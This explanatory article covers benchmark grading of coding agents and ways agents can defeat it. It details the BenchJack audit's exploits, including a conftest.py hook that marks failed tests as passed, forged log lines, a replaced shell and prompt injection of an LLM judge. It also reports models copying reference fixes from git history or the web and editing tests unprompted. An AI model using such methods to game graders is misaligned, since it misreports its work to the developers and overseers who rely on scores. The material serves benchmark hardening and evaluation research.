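# Hidden tests as graders of coding agents, and how an agent's work can reach the grader

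## How hidden tests grade a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that can use tools to read files, edit them and run commands. It takes a programming task, such as fixing a bug, and works through many steps alone before it submits a result. Researchers and companies compare these agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Most coding benchmarks rely on hidden tests, which are short programs that the agent does not see while it works. They call the agent's code with chosen inputs and compare the output with an expected answer.

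Companies use hidden-test scores to decide which model to deploy, as Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues note in *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026). Some developers also use them to judge risk. OpenAI, for example, tracked one such benchmark as a sign of how far its models could act on their own (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

However, an agent can score well on hidden tests without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The grader has to run the agent's code to find out whether it works, and that code can do things besides computing the right result. The expected answers also have to be stored somewhere, and the agent may come across them. How easily an agent can exploit either weakness depends on the details of the grading. We start with SWE-bench, from researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago, because several later benchmarks copied its procedure.

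### A task made from an old bug fix

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) took its tasks from the history of open-source software. Suppose a Python library for websites has a function that works out how many pages a list of entries needs. A user files a complaint, called an "issue", on GitHub, the site where the project keeps its code. With 25 entries and ten to a page, the function returns 2, so the last five entries never appear. The cause is a division that rounds down. A maintainer makes it round up and adds a test that 101 entries need 11 pages. The fix and the test are in the same "pull request", a batch of changes that the maintainers "merge" when they accept it into the project.

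That record contains everything needed to build a benchmark task. The issue becomes the task description, and the repository (the project's files and their history) as it stood just before the merge becomes the starting point. Jimenez and colleagues split the pull request by file name into two patches, which are text files that list the lines to remove and add. The "test patch" contains the changes to test files, and the reference fix, also called the gold patch, contains the rest.

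They then ran the tests twice, first with only the test patch in place and then with the reference fix added. In the invented library, the test with 101 entries fails the first time and passes the second, so it is a fail-to-pass test, which checks whether the bug is gone. The same test file has two older tests. One checks that 100 entries need ten pages, and the other checks that an empty list needs none. Both pass in both runs, so they are pass-to-pass tests, meant to catch a fix that breaks something else.

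Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. Only 11,407 were merged, resolved an issue and changed the tests. After the double run, 2,294 remained. They dropped candidates that would not install or had no fail-to-pass test, as well as those whose tests call functions introduced in the reference fix, since nobody could guess the names. The web framework Django accounts for 850 of the 2,294.

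The median task has a fix of about 15 lines, 51 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test, so the grader typically relies on a single test to determine whether the agent fixed the bug. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the benchmark runs only the tests in files that the test patch touches, so the pass-to-pass tests can miss damage elsewhere in the project.

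Later versions of SWE-bench differ mainly in which tasks they keep. SWE-bench Verified has 500. To choose them, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three people labelling each one, and discarded 68.3% for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other faults. OpenAI, which sells models that this benchmark scores, said the original set made models look weaker than they were. It worked with SWE-bench's authors on the selection and has since withdrawn its support for SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro, a later and harder benchmark of the same type, has 731 public tasks.

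### From patch to verdict

An agent attempting the invented task receives the text of the issue and the repository in its unfixed state. It works in a container, a closed-off set of files and processes on a larger machine. The research organisation Epoch AI has published the set-up scripts for these containers. The scripts copy the repository with its full history, reset the files to the version before the fix and remove the link to the original on GitHub. Inside the container, the agent can run the existing tests, write new ones and edit any file.

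A coding agent submits much less than it worked on. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* defines a submission as the task's identifier, the model's name and a patch. SWE-bench calls this a "prediction", the usual machine-learning word for a model's output. The patch does not include any extra packages the agent installed or programs it left running in the background.

SWE-bench's *Harness API* reproduces the code of the harness, the software that sets up a task and collects the results. To grade an attempt, the harness creates a new container from a stored image of the task, copies in the agent's patch and tries to apply it with up to four commands, each more tolerant of small mismatches than the last. If none works, the attempt ends as an error. Otherwise the harness copies in a script and runs it under a time limit. The script restores the known test files, which erases any edits the agent made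 to them, and then starts the test runner, the program that executes the tests and prints each outcome.

The order of these steps has changed since 2023. The original paper's procedure applied the test patch first and the submission second, so a submission that edited a test file would have changed the tests used to grade it. The current order prevents this only for the files the script restores. Any other file the submission adds is still there when the test runner starts. The audit in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) used this gap to forge passing results for all 500 Verified tasks.

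The harness saves everything the tests printed as a log. A small program called a parser then extracts the test names and outcomes from the log into a table. It first looks between two markers that show where the test output begins and ends. If it finds no results there, it searches the whole log. The parser runs outside the container, where the submission cannot change it, but its only input is text from inside the container.

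The harness then looks up each test on the task's two lists. A missing test counts as a failure. So does a skipped fail-to-pass test, and a comment in the code explains that otherwise a patch that made every such test skip would earn full marks. A skipped pass-to-pass test is acceptable. For six JavaScript projects listed in the code, only a recorded failure counts against the submission, and a missing test counts as a success. Finally, the harness checks the exit status of the test command, a number that also comes from the container and is normally zero when the command succeeds. If the command ended with an error but the log shows no failure, the harness discards the result.

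The rule for the verdict is strict. A task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes, and

score = resolved tasks ÷ all tasks.

Two patches for the invented bug illustrate the rule. The first rounds the division up. The second keeps the old division and always adds one page, which gives the right number for the user's 25 entries and may look fine to someone in a hurry.

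| Hidden test | Type | Unfixed code | Patch that rounds up | Patch that adds one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 entries need 11 pages | fail-to-pass | 10, fails | 11, passes | 11, passes |
| 100 entries need 10 pages | pass-to-pass | 10, passes | 10, passes | 11, fails |
| 0 entries need 0 pages | pass-to-pass | 0, passes | 0, passes | 1, fails |
| Verdict | | | resolved | not resolved |

The second patch fixes the bug in the issue but gives every list of exactly 100 entries a blank last page. This is a regression, a fault in something that used to work, and the patch gets no credit. The harness reserves a "partial" status for submissions that pass some of the fail-to-pass tests and all of the pass-to-pass tests, but that status adds nothing to the score.

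Real tasks can be about this small. OpenAI gives one from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, as an example of a good task. The issue reports that a function crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the fail-to-pass test checks that the function now returns that expression.

An agent's score also depends on which tasks are counted in the total. Suppose that out of 500 tasks an agent resolves 390, fails the tests on 95, submits an empty patch for five, and gets no result on the last ten because a container did not start or the run timed out. Its score is 390 out of 500, or 78%. Leaving out the 15 tasks without a graded result would raise it to 80.4%. SWE-bench flags failures that appear to be the environment's fault but keeps them in the total. Evaluators use different totals. The results on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page cover only the 484 of the 500 tasks that Epoch validated on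 its own machines, so a small gap between two published scores may come from the different totals alone.

### Grading the state of a machine

A bug fix can be submitted as a patch, but much command-line work, such as setting up a web server or getting an old program to compile, produces no patch. For these tasks, the benchmark grades the state the agent leaves the machine in. Terminal-Bench is the best-known collection of such tasks. If the task were to serve a certain page from a web server, a test would request the page and compare the response with the expected text.

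That test works only if the server is running, and the server is running where the agent started it. The simplest solution is to run the tests on the agent's machine, as Terminal-Bench 2.0 does, according to Houlamy and colleagues. The work environment, where the agent does the task, is then also the test environment, where the hidden tests run. SWE-bench uses a separate container for each and passes only the patch between them. In Terminal-Bench, everything the agent installed, replaced or left running is still in place when grading begins, and this may include programs that the tests call.

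DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer engineering jobs, uses the same task framework as Terminal-Bench, but its grading is similar to SWE-bench's. It applies the agent's patch to a separate environment and runs the tests there.

### What containers and other barriers separate

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses the code inside it can reach. Benchmarks build sandboxes from several mechanisms, and each mechanism isolates different things.

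An image is a stored copy of a file system that includes the operating system's files, the programming language, the libraries and the repository. Every container started from an image begins in the same state, so an attempt run in a new container doesn't inherit file changes from earlier attempts. The image does not limit what a program can do once it is running. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* describes three layers of images: general tools at the bottom, then a project's dependencies, then the setup for the individual task.

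A container separates a group of processes from the rest of the machine. The programs inside have their own files and normally see only their own processes and network connections. They share the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, which allocates memory and controls access to files and devices. A flaw in the kernel or a careless setting can therefore let a program escape the container, and Houlamy and colleagues cite work in which current models exploited a badly configured one. Settings are also loosened for ordinary reasons, as in SWE-bench's harness, which gives its grading containers an extra administrative privilege because some tests need to launch a web browser.

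An evaluator can use user permissions to protect the scoring code from an agent in the same container. Each file and process belongs to an account, and the kernel refuses access to accounts without the right permission, so the evaluator can put the scoring code under one account and the agent under another. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used this approach in its Task Standard, a common format for agent tasks. The protection ends if the agent gains access to the administrator's account, which can read and change nearly everything.

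A virtual machine runs its own operating system kernel on simulated hardware, so code that takes over that kernel still has to break out of the simulated hardware to reach the host. Virtual machines usually use more memory and start more slowly than containers, although lighter versions exist. Many agent benchmarks run on Docker, the most common container software.

### Why the grader has to run the code

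Hidden tests grade a patch by running it, because correct patches can differ in their text. A grader that compared the patch with the reference fix line by line would execute nothing and need none of these barriers, but two programmers seldom write the same lines. In the invented library, one might call a ready-made rounding function, while another adds nine to the number of entries before dividing by ten. Both are right for pages of ten. A text comparison would reject at least one of them. This is a false fail, a verdict that rejects work that solves the task. Jimenez and colleagues count the freedom to depart from the original fix among the merits of their benchmark, and that freedom exists only because the tests check behaviour.

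A person can work out what a few lines of code do by reading them, but the repositories here average 438,000 lines. In general, no procedure can decide from a program's text what the program will do, a result that goes back to the 1930s. Reviewers could judge the patches one at a time, but a benchmark has to grade hundreds of tasks for every new model. Running the code takes little effort and gives everyone the same answer, at least when the tests are sound. The exceptions are tasks that ask for a finished product, such as a table of results, which the grader can open and check.

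When a Python test imports the submitted library, the test and the submission run in one process with the same memory and permissions. Python lets code replace almost anything else in its process, including the function that compares two values and the part of the test runner that records the outcome. Running everything in a container protects the host machine but not the test, because the test is in the container with the submission.

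### Two directions of leakage

The failures that follow from this run in two directions.

In one, grading information reaches the agent: the hidden tests, the expected answers or the reference fix. Suppose the agent working on the invented bug learned that the hidden test uses 101 entries. It could leave the faulty division alone and add a special case that returns 11 for that number. All three tests would pass and the harness would mark the task as resolved, but the user with 25 entries would still be missing five of them. This verdict would be a false pass, meaning that it accepts work that does not solve the task. SWE-bench's tasks come from public projects, so the real fixes are on the internet and may be in a model's training data. A copy of the repository's history can also contain them. The agent can also write code that looks for the expected value in the test environment while the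 tests are running, without seeing the answer itself.

The submission can also influence the grader. The function stays broken, but the agent's work changes something the verdict depends on, such as a test file, the test runner, a program the tests call, or the text the parser reads. The agent doesn't need to know the right answer to do this. A patch that turned every reported failure into a pass would work as well on a task no one has ever solved as on the page-counting bug.

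Houlamy and colleagues divide the known attacks into six classes. One, disclosure of evaluation information, belongs to the first direction. Four belong mainly to the second: forged results, tampering with the checks, interference between test cases, and output designed to disrupt the program that reads it. The sixth, misuse of network access, often serves the first direction, as when agents searched the web for walkthroughs or installed a newer version of the software that already contained the fix.

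A safeguard that keeps answers from reaching the agent may not keep the agent's work from interfering with the grading, and vice versa. Cutting off the network keeps the agent from looking up the published fix, but its patch can still print its own test results. Running the tests in a fresh container gets rid of whatever the agent left on its machine, but if the expected answers are in that container too, the submitted code can read them when it runs.

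## An audit that scored near-perfectly without solving tasks

In May 2026, Hao Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published an audit of ten agent benchmarks, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*. Their program, BenchJack, searches a benchmark's code for ways to score without doing the tasks. It found at least one in every benchmark, and on nine of the ten the resulting score was close to perfect. The exploit for SWE-bench Verified required only one added file with nine lines of code.

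### One added file in SWE-bench

Many of SWE-bench's Python projects run their tests with pytest. Developers can customize pytest by adding a file named conftest.py to the project, which pytest loads automatically when it starts. The file can contain hooks, which are functions that pytest calls at fixed points in a run. One hook runs after each test and can change the recorded outcome. It has legitimate uses, such as adding details to the report of a failed test.

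Take the invented page-counting bug again, and a submission that leaves the faulty function alone. It only adds a conftest.py whose hook marks every finished test as passed. Grading then goes like this:

1. The harness applies the patch in a new container and accepts whatever files the patch adds.
2. The harness restores the test files named in the project's own test patch. The new conftest.py is not one of them, so it stays.
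3. Pytest starts and loads conftest.py as if the project's developers had written it. From here on, the submission's code runs in the same process as the tests.
4. The test with 101 entries calls the function, gets 10 instead of 11 and fails, as it should. The hook changes the record from failed to passed, and pytest prints the changed record.
5. The parser copies "passed" from the log into its table.
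6. The harness finds all three tests listed as passed and marks the task as resolved.

The test worked correctly, and only its reported result is false. Houlamy and colleagues therefore count this exploit among forged results, separately from attacks that alter the tests. The submission doesn't need the expected answer, so the same file can be reused across tasks.

The conftest.py file may not have worked on all 500 tasks. Django, which supplies more than a third of the original SWE-bench tasks, uses its own test runner, which does not load conftest.py. Wang and colleagues write in one place that the file passes "almost all" tasks and in another that the same patch passed 500 out of 500. They do not explain how it affected Django.

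SWE-bench's maintainers know about the weakness. According to a comment in the current grading code, a patch can print its own "PASSED" lines, for example through conftest.py. The harness therefore compares the log with the test command's exit status.

That check catches crude forgeries. In one version of the exploit that Wang and colleagues describe, the hook prints a passing line for every test and then empties the list of tests, so none of them runs. Pytest exits with an error status when it runs no tests. The harness rejects the result because that status contradicts the log, which shows only passes.

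The version that rewrites outcomes passes the check, because pytest works out its exit status from the records that the hook has changed and so reports success. According to Houlamy and colleagues, the harness catches printed passing lines only when the test command also exits with an error. The check also has no effect if the log contains any failed test, because a genuine run with a failure ends with an error too. A failed test that is on neither of the task's two lists does not affect the submission's grade. The audit's description of the harness does not mention the check, so the maintainers may have added it afterwards.

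Relying on the log can produce wrong verdicts even when nobody is cheating. *UTBoost* (2025), a study by Boxi Yu and colleagues, found that SWE-bench's parser could not read many test results, such as those that ran over several lines. With a corrected parser, they identified 64 wrong patches that SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of the tasks, had marked as passed. This probably happened because the lists of tests that count came from a parser with the same defects, which left out any test it could not read.

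### How the audit worked

Evaluators often check for cheating after a run by having another language model read the trajectories. Wang and colleagues argue that such monitors are unreliable and come too late, and that designers should attack a benchmark before anyone uses it. BenchJack does this by directing a coding agent, in this study Anthropic's Claude Code, through three stages.

The auditing agent first reads the benchmark's code to find where an evaluation starts, which functions compute the score, where the answers are, and what kind of environment the tested agent gets. It also marks every point where something the tested agent controls enters the grader. In SWE-bench, these points include the patch and the test log.

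The auditing agent then scans for eight known classes of flaw and reports whether each is present, absent or uncertain, citing the file and line as evidence. Ordinary code scanners help find some flaws, such as places where a grader runs text as code, but they are less useful for errors of logic. Each finding goes into a ledger with its severity and the tasks it affects.

In the last stage, the auditing agent writes an exploit, runs the benchmark with it and improves it until it passes as many tasks as possible. This also checks the audit, because a language model can report a flaw that does not exist. Confirming hundreds of findings by hand is slow, and it is much easier to confirm that a run scored high without solving any tasks.

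An exploit counts only if an agent in a normal evaluation could carry it out. It has to start the benchmark with the official command and use the benchmark's usual agent software, or a minimal agent if there is none. It cannot change the benchmark's files beforehand, depend on a mistake by the person running the evaluation, or use information that a model would not see. BenchJack can replace the language model with a stand-in that returns prepared replies.

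Two of the exploits stretch these rules. WebArena is a benchmark of tasks on websites, and a language model judges the answers to some of them. In the audit, the stand-in model also received the judge's questions and replied that the answers were correct. For tasks that check the content of a web page, a stand-in website supplied the required text. An agent in an ordinary evaluation controls neither the judge nor the website, but it could still have passed many of the tasks by reading the reference answers from the disk, as the exploit did.

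The other case is MLE-bench, which is made of machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The exploit downloads the original competition data and rebuilds the hidden answers from it. This is a real weakness, because the benchmark's open network connection would let a real agent do the same. But the exploit should not have counted, because BenchJack's instructions forbid the tested agent to download files in order to cheat.

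### Eight kinds of flaw

Wang and colleagues derived their eight classes from earlier reports of reward hacking. Only one class, answers shipped with the test, covers grading information that reaches the agent. For example, the public repository of NetArena, a network management benchmark, contained a file of 5,000 questions with their answers. An agent that could read the file only had to look up its question.

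Several classes of flaw let the agent's work reach the grader. One is isolation failure, in which the agent and the grader share an environment. SkillsBench, which measures how much written instructions help coding agents, runs its tests in the same container where the agent worked with administrator rights. The exploit replaced the test runner throughout that container and wrote full marks into the result file.

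A grader can also run the agent's output as code, which security researchers call remote code execution. AgentBench, a collection of varied agent tasks, did this with answers to its database questions. One answer could replace the grader's comparison function and make every later answer pass.

Some graders accept results that the agent could have written itself, a type of flaw the paper calls "trusting untrusted output". FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very long programming projects, reads each score from a file in a folder the agent can write to. The exploit put a perfect score there before grading began.

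Excessive permissions make the other flaws worse. AgentBench's grading container had control over Docker on the host machine, although it only needed to compare database answers. Code injected through an answer could therefore have taken over the whole machine, though BenchJack's exploit only changed the scores.

When the judge is a language model, an agent can write instructions to it, which is called prompt injection. WebArena pasted the agent's answer into the judge's prompt without marking where the answer began and ended. An answer could claim that the rubric required a verdict of "correct" and tell the judge to ignore anything to the contrary.

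The remaining two classes involve no tampering, because the grader accepts too much. One is weak string matching, which also occurred in WebArena. For many tasks, it only checked whether the expected word appeared somewhere in the answer. A single answer listing every number from 0 to 999, along with "yes" and "no", passed the check for a whole group of tasks.

The paper calls other errors of this sort gaps in evaluation logic. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, includes some impossible tasks, and the right response is to say that they can't be done. The benchmark gave full credit on these tasks to any agent whose last action was to declare failure, so an agent could pass them without looking at them.

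BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws across the ten benchmarks. That number comes from the flaw scan, in which a language model lists suspected flaws, and the exploits confirmed only the flaws they used. The classes also overlap. Wang and colleagues use the conftest.py exploit as their example of an isolation failure, but their overview table lists SWE-bench Verified under the class for trusting untrusted output. The count for any one class therefore depends a good deal on how the auditing agent labelled its findings.

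Most flaws affected either a single task or the entire benchmark. Isolation failures were fairly rare, but one was usually enough to pass every task. Code execution and logic gaps were common and often had to be exploited task by task. The near-perfect scores therefore came from a few design decisions, and fixing a hundred faulty tasks could leave the score just as easy to forge.

The paper turns the eight classes into a checklist for benchmark designers, with 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups. The isolation questions include whether the grading code runs outside the agent's container and whether the reference answers are missing from the agent's files. Other questions cover whether the grader runs the agent's text as code, whether crashed tasks stay in the total, and whether the agent has administrator rights it does not need. One calls for submitting an empty answer to every task,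 since any task that gives credit for an empty answer has a fault in its logic.

SWE-bench shows how a benchmark could do well on some of these questions and still be open to forgery. It already grades in a separate container, but the patch carries the conftest.py file into that container. Submitting an empty patch wouldn't reveal the flaw either, because the fail-to-pass tests would fail and the patch would earn nothing. The last group of questions, which asks designers to attack their own benchmark, includes one that does expose the flaw. It asks what would happen if the agent controlled each input the scoring code reads, which in SWE-bench includes the test log.

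### Scores before and after repair

The table shows how many tasks passed with the original exploit, and how many passed with a new exploit after one round of repairs.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Original exploit | New exploit after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | 903 | 300 (33%) | 135 (15%) |
| FrontierSWE | 17 | 17 (100%) | 17 (100%) |
| MLE-bench | 75 | 74 (99%) | 74 (99%) |
| NetArena | 5,030 | 5,000 (99%) | 3,487 (69%) |
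| OSWorld | 369 | 369 (100%) | 29 (8%) |
| SkillsBench | 88 | 79 (90%) | 79 (90%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 731 (100%) | 171 (23%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 500 (100%) | 400 (80%) |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 | 241 (100%) | 228 (95%) |
| WebArena | 812 | 812 (100%) | 52 (6%) |

AgentBench is the exception among the ten because the exploit worked only on its database questions. The paper says that only AgentBench fell below 90%, but SkillsBench comes to 89.8%. It also lists 89 tasks for Terminal-Bench in its overview but 241 in its detailed results.

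These figures differ from those first reported. In April 2026, the Berkeley team announced results for eight benchmarks, and Buntz (2026) reported a score of 73% on OSWorld in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*. In the later paper, the exploit passed every OSWorld task.

To repair each benchmark, Wang and colleagues gave a second coding agent the exploit and the ledger of flaws and had it change the benchmark's code. The original exploits then stopped working almost everywhere. But when BenchJack audited the repaired versions, the share of forgeable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four benchmarks, which did not include SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench.

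On SWE-bench Verified, the repair made the harness reject any patch that touched conftest.py or a few similar files. The parser ignored passing lines that did not look like real test names, and it no longer searched the whole log when it found nothing between the markers. The harness also stopped treating tasks with no tests on either list as resolved. These changes blocked the original exploit.

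The new exploit avoided the forbidden files. A test has to import the library it is testing, and importing a Python library runs the library's code. The patch therefore added its code to an ordinary library file, the kind a real bug fix might change. That code worked out the names of the hidden tests from the grading script in the container, printed a correctly formatted passing line for each, and ended the process before any test ran. It also set the exit status to zero, so it would have passed the harness's exit-status check. The exploit failed on 100 tasks, mostly from Django, where it did not always guess the format of the test names correctly.

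To close this route, the grader would have to stop basing its verdict on text that the submission's own process can print. Forbidding changes to more files would not help, because a bug fix has to be able to change the library.

The original Terminal-Bench exploit replaced a download tool. The fix put a random code before and after the test output so that the parser would read only text from the real test run. But the agent still had administrator access to the machine where the tests ran. The new exploit replaced the shell, the program that carries out commands, with one that printed a passing line between the two codes, so the parser accepted that line as real test output.

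Other repairs failed in simpler ways. SkillsBench's new version deleted suspicious files below a certain size, so the next exploit padded its files with comments. OSWorld began requiring an agent to try a few actions before declaring a task impossible, so the exploit had the agent wait a few times first.

The FrontierSWE result partly reflects the auditors' set-up. They could not download the benchmark's real container images, so they used a minimal substitute in which several test scripts stopped before the new protections ran. Wang and colleagues say the exploit also succeeded where the protections did run.

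They then repeated the cycle of attack and repair on the four benchmarks that had held up best. Within three rounds, a pass could still be forged on fewer than 10% of each benchmark's tasks, and BenchJack found no working exploit on OSWorld or WebArena. They conclude that repairs work on benchmarks whose basic design is sound and that the others need a redesign. Houlamy and colleagues cite this conclusion in arguing for separating the tests from the verdict.

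The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues selected the four because one round of repairs had already worked on them, so it is not surprising that two more rounds also worked. AgentBench started at 33%, so its fall below 10% is less impressive than the abstract's "near 100%" suggests. A result of zero means only that this auditor found nothing more. Claude Code was both attacker and defender, and a stronger attacker might find more.

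SWE-bench Pro fits the explanation least well. The paper's overview table lists it with two major flaws, a shared environment and trust in the agent's output. The original exploit used both, since the parser was in the same container as the submission and the submission overwrote it. But the paper later groups SWE-bench Pro with the benchmarks that have no major design flaw.

The repairs probably explain the difference. The repaired version runs the parser on the host machine instead of in the container, makes the grading files read-only, cuts off the network, and rejects any run in which an expected test appears as failed. These changes come close to a redesign, so SWE-bench Pro's later results describe the repaired version. In the original, passing results can still be forged for all 731 tasks.

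In the repaired version, the new exploits worked on three Python projects. For two of them, the patch put a conftest.py in a subfolder that the clean-up had missed. For the third, it added a fake Python program that ran in place of the tests. The 171 forged tasks are nearly two thirds of the 266 Python tasks. The other 465 of the 731 tasks are not in Python, so pytest files have no effect on them. The auditors had no working exploit for the tasks they had not forged, but one may still exist.

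Wang and colleagues think the best predictor of a lasting repair is whether the text the grader reads comes from a different process, user account or container than the agent's. FrontierSWE, NetArena, Terminal-Bench and SkillsBench lacked this separation, and all four remained easy to exploit. SWE-bench Pro fits the pattern only partly, since its parser is now outside the container but still reads a log printed by a process that has loaded the submission.

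MLE-bench remained vulnerable after its repair moved the private answers to the host machine, where the agent could not reach them. The agent could still exploit 74 of the 75 competitions by matching the test items with the original data on Kaggle. Separating the grader from the agent can prevent tampering, but it does not stop the agent from finding answers that are already public.

### Did anyone use these exploits?

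The audit shows that someone could have forged a perfect score on SWE-bench Verified, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that any published score was forged. They report that they did not observe frontier models using these exploits in normal runs, and that some might be hard for a model to come up with.

BenchJack had advantages that an ordinary agent lacks. It was told to cheat, it could read the entire grader, and it could run the benchmark repeatedly to see which tasks still failed. An agent working on a SWE-bench task submits one patch and gets no feedback from the hidden tests.

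These advantages matter less for the first SWE-bench exploit, which is nine lines long, uses a documented feature of pytest and works without any knowledge of the task. SWE-bench's grading code is public, and now the exploit is too, so a model could have learned about both in training. The advantages matter more for the exploit that beat the repaired version, because an agent would have to know how the harness names tests and reads its log, and it couldn't try again if it got a detail wrong.

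On SWE-bench, a forgery of this kind would also leave evidence in the patch, because a hook that marks every test as passed is easy to recognise. Anyone who has the patches behind a published score can search them for such a hook. Wang and colleagues did not report such a search, so the audit gives no estimate of how many past results are false. On benchmarks that grade the agent's own machine, one would instead search the record of the agent's commands.

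The cheating that evaluators have documented on SWE-bench Verified involves copying real fixes, which pass the tests without any need to forge a result. In *Cheating on AI agent evaluations* (2025), NIST, the US standards agency, describes how agents learned about the future state of a repository from its version history, and names internet access as another common way for agents to find solutions. Wang and colleagues mention a model, IQuest-Coder-V1, that copied about a quarter of its correct answers from version history.

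However, Houlamy and colleagues list cases from other evaluations in which models edited the tests or replaced the scoring code without anyone asking them to attack the benchmark. We therefore can't safely assume that no model would try the same on SWE-bench. For now, the audit is a good reason to ask for the patches along with the score.

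## Agents that looked up the fix in the repository or online

Searching the published patches would catch a forged test result but not a copied fix, because the copied code is correct and nothing in the patch looks suspicious. Finding out where the code came from requires reading the trajectory, the record of the agent's reasoning and commands. Since 2025, several groups have read trajectories and found agents copying fixes from the repository's history and from the web.

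SWE-bench and its successors use bugs that projects have already fixed in public, so the fix is on GitHub and often also in the container where the agent works.

### What a reset leaves behind

Git is a program that records a project's history as commits. Each commit contains a snapshot of the files, a message and links to the commits before it. Named references point to some commits. A branch points to the latest commit in a line of work, and a tag usually marks a release.

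Suppose the maintainers of the invented page-counting library fixed their bug in March and released version 2.4 in May. In June, someone builds a benchmark task from the fix by copying the repository with its full history and resetting the files to their February state. The reset restores the bug, but the March commit is still in git's database. The tag for version 2.4 leads to it, because each commit links to the ones before it. An agent can list the commits under every reference, look for one that mentions page counts, and print the change.

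SWE-bench's set-up scripts removed the repository's link to GitHub, which git calls the "remote". This also deleted git's local record of the remote's branches. Tags do not belong to a remote, so they stayed, along with the commits that could be reached from them.

Deleting the tags would not have removed the fix either. As Gui explains in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), git keeps commits that no reference points to until it runs a clean-up. Even then, it keeps recent ones by default, and it keeps any listed in the reflog, git's record of where each reference used to point. To remove the fix, the benchmark's makers have to delete the later references and the reflog, then force the clean-up.

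Finding a fix in a project's history can take very little work. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test in which researchers left in place the full history of bluemonday, a library that strips dangerous code from web pages. Before editing anything, the agent searched the history once for an issue number and found a commit with the same change as the real fix.

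### The first reports

In 2025, Jacob Kahn reported on SWE-bench's GitHub page that agents working on SWE-bench Verified had used git commands to read later commits containing the reference fix. The maintainers replied that this was an ordinary bug. They had mistakenly believed that their code hid the later history, and they had now patched it. They said that only recent models used the loophole, and only in a small fraction of runs. They based this estimate on a quick preliminary search because they had no automatic way to check old trajectories.

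Patching the published images does not change the copies people have already downloaded. IQuestLab, a developer of open models, first reported that IQuest-Coder-V1 scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. According to AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the lab had used outdated images that still contained the later commits, and a new run in the official environment gave 76.2%. Outsiders spotted the problem because IQuestLab had published its trajectories.

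The correction was 5.2 points. But Wang and colleagues, whose audit also mentions this model, say that it copied about a quarter of its correct answers, which would account for about 20 points. The model must have solved most of those tasks without the fix when it ran again. The larger audits show the same gap between the amount of copying and the change in score.

### Lookups on SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro had the same flaw. Users reported it in 2025, but the published images still leaked the following spring, when Poolside, a company that trains and sells coding models, encountered the problem. Its evaluation team found that the benchmark score of a Laguna M.1 training run had jumped about 20% over a weekend, to roughly 64%. That would have put the model at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped.

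*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes an agent working on a task from the automation tool Ansible. The agent searched the repository's history for the name of a function, noticed a recent commit that did what the task asked, and printed the whole change. Poolside then removed all history outside the current branch.

Some agents went online and tried to copy the project from GitHub. When Poolside blocked GitHub, they tried web archives, another code-hosting site, and package registries, which distribute finished software libraries. Not all of these attempts worked. Adams and colleagues also found the history leak in Multi-SWE-bench, a related benchmark. SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, no longer had the other branches but still had the tags. Poolside sent repairs to the makers of SWE-bench Pro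 and Multi-SWE-bench.

Later in May 2026, the start-up Datacurve published an audit of SWE-bench Pro together with DeepSWE, its own competing benchmark. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random and had ten model configurations attempt each one three times, for about 90 trajectories per configuration. A language model reviewed the trajectories and found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had each read the fix in the repository's history and pasted it into the patch in more than 12% of their trajectories.

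Datacurve also gives figures of 18% for Opus 4.7 and 25% for Opus 4.6, as shares of the trajectories that passed. These are consistent with the first figure, since 12% of 90 is about 11 trajectories, which is 18% of about 61 passes for Opus 4.7 and 25% of 44 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 has the higher share mainly because it passed less often. These percentages are rough because there were only about 11 cases per model and no human reviewed them.

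In Datacurve's sample, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never took a fix from the repository's history, and Google's Gemini models did so in about 1% of trajectories. However, Adams and colleagues cite a Terminal-Bench run in which GPT-5.4 had to extract the moves of a text adventure from a video and searched a speedrunning website for them instead.

In mid-June, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its ranking of coding agents because some models had copied fixes from the repository history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm switched to DeepSWE, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points, overtaking Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. DeepSWE's tasks are also much larger, so the change in ranking doesn't measure how much the leak had helped.

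### Cursor's audit of 731 trajectories

Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in agents, reviewed many more SWE-bench Pro trajectories of a single model than Datacurve did. Jain reported the results in June 2026 in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. Cursor's own coding model, Composer, competes with Anthropic's models.

Cursor gave an auditing agent 731 trajectories of Opus 4.8 Max (Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting). The auditor read each task description and full trajectory, then decided whether Opus had retrieved the known answer. Cursor did not show it whether the attempt had passed, so it could not treat a pass as a sign of copying.

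In 57% of the 731 trajectories, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the git history. The headline figure of 63% has a different denominator because it is the share of successful attempts in which the agent retrieved the fix. Jain reports no comparison with human reviewers, so all three figures depend on the auditor's judgement.

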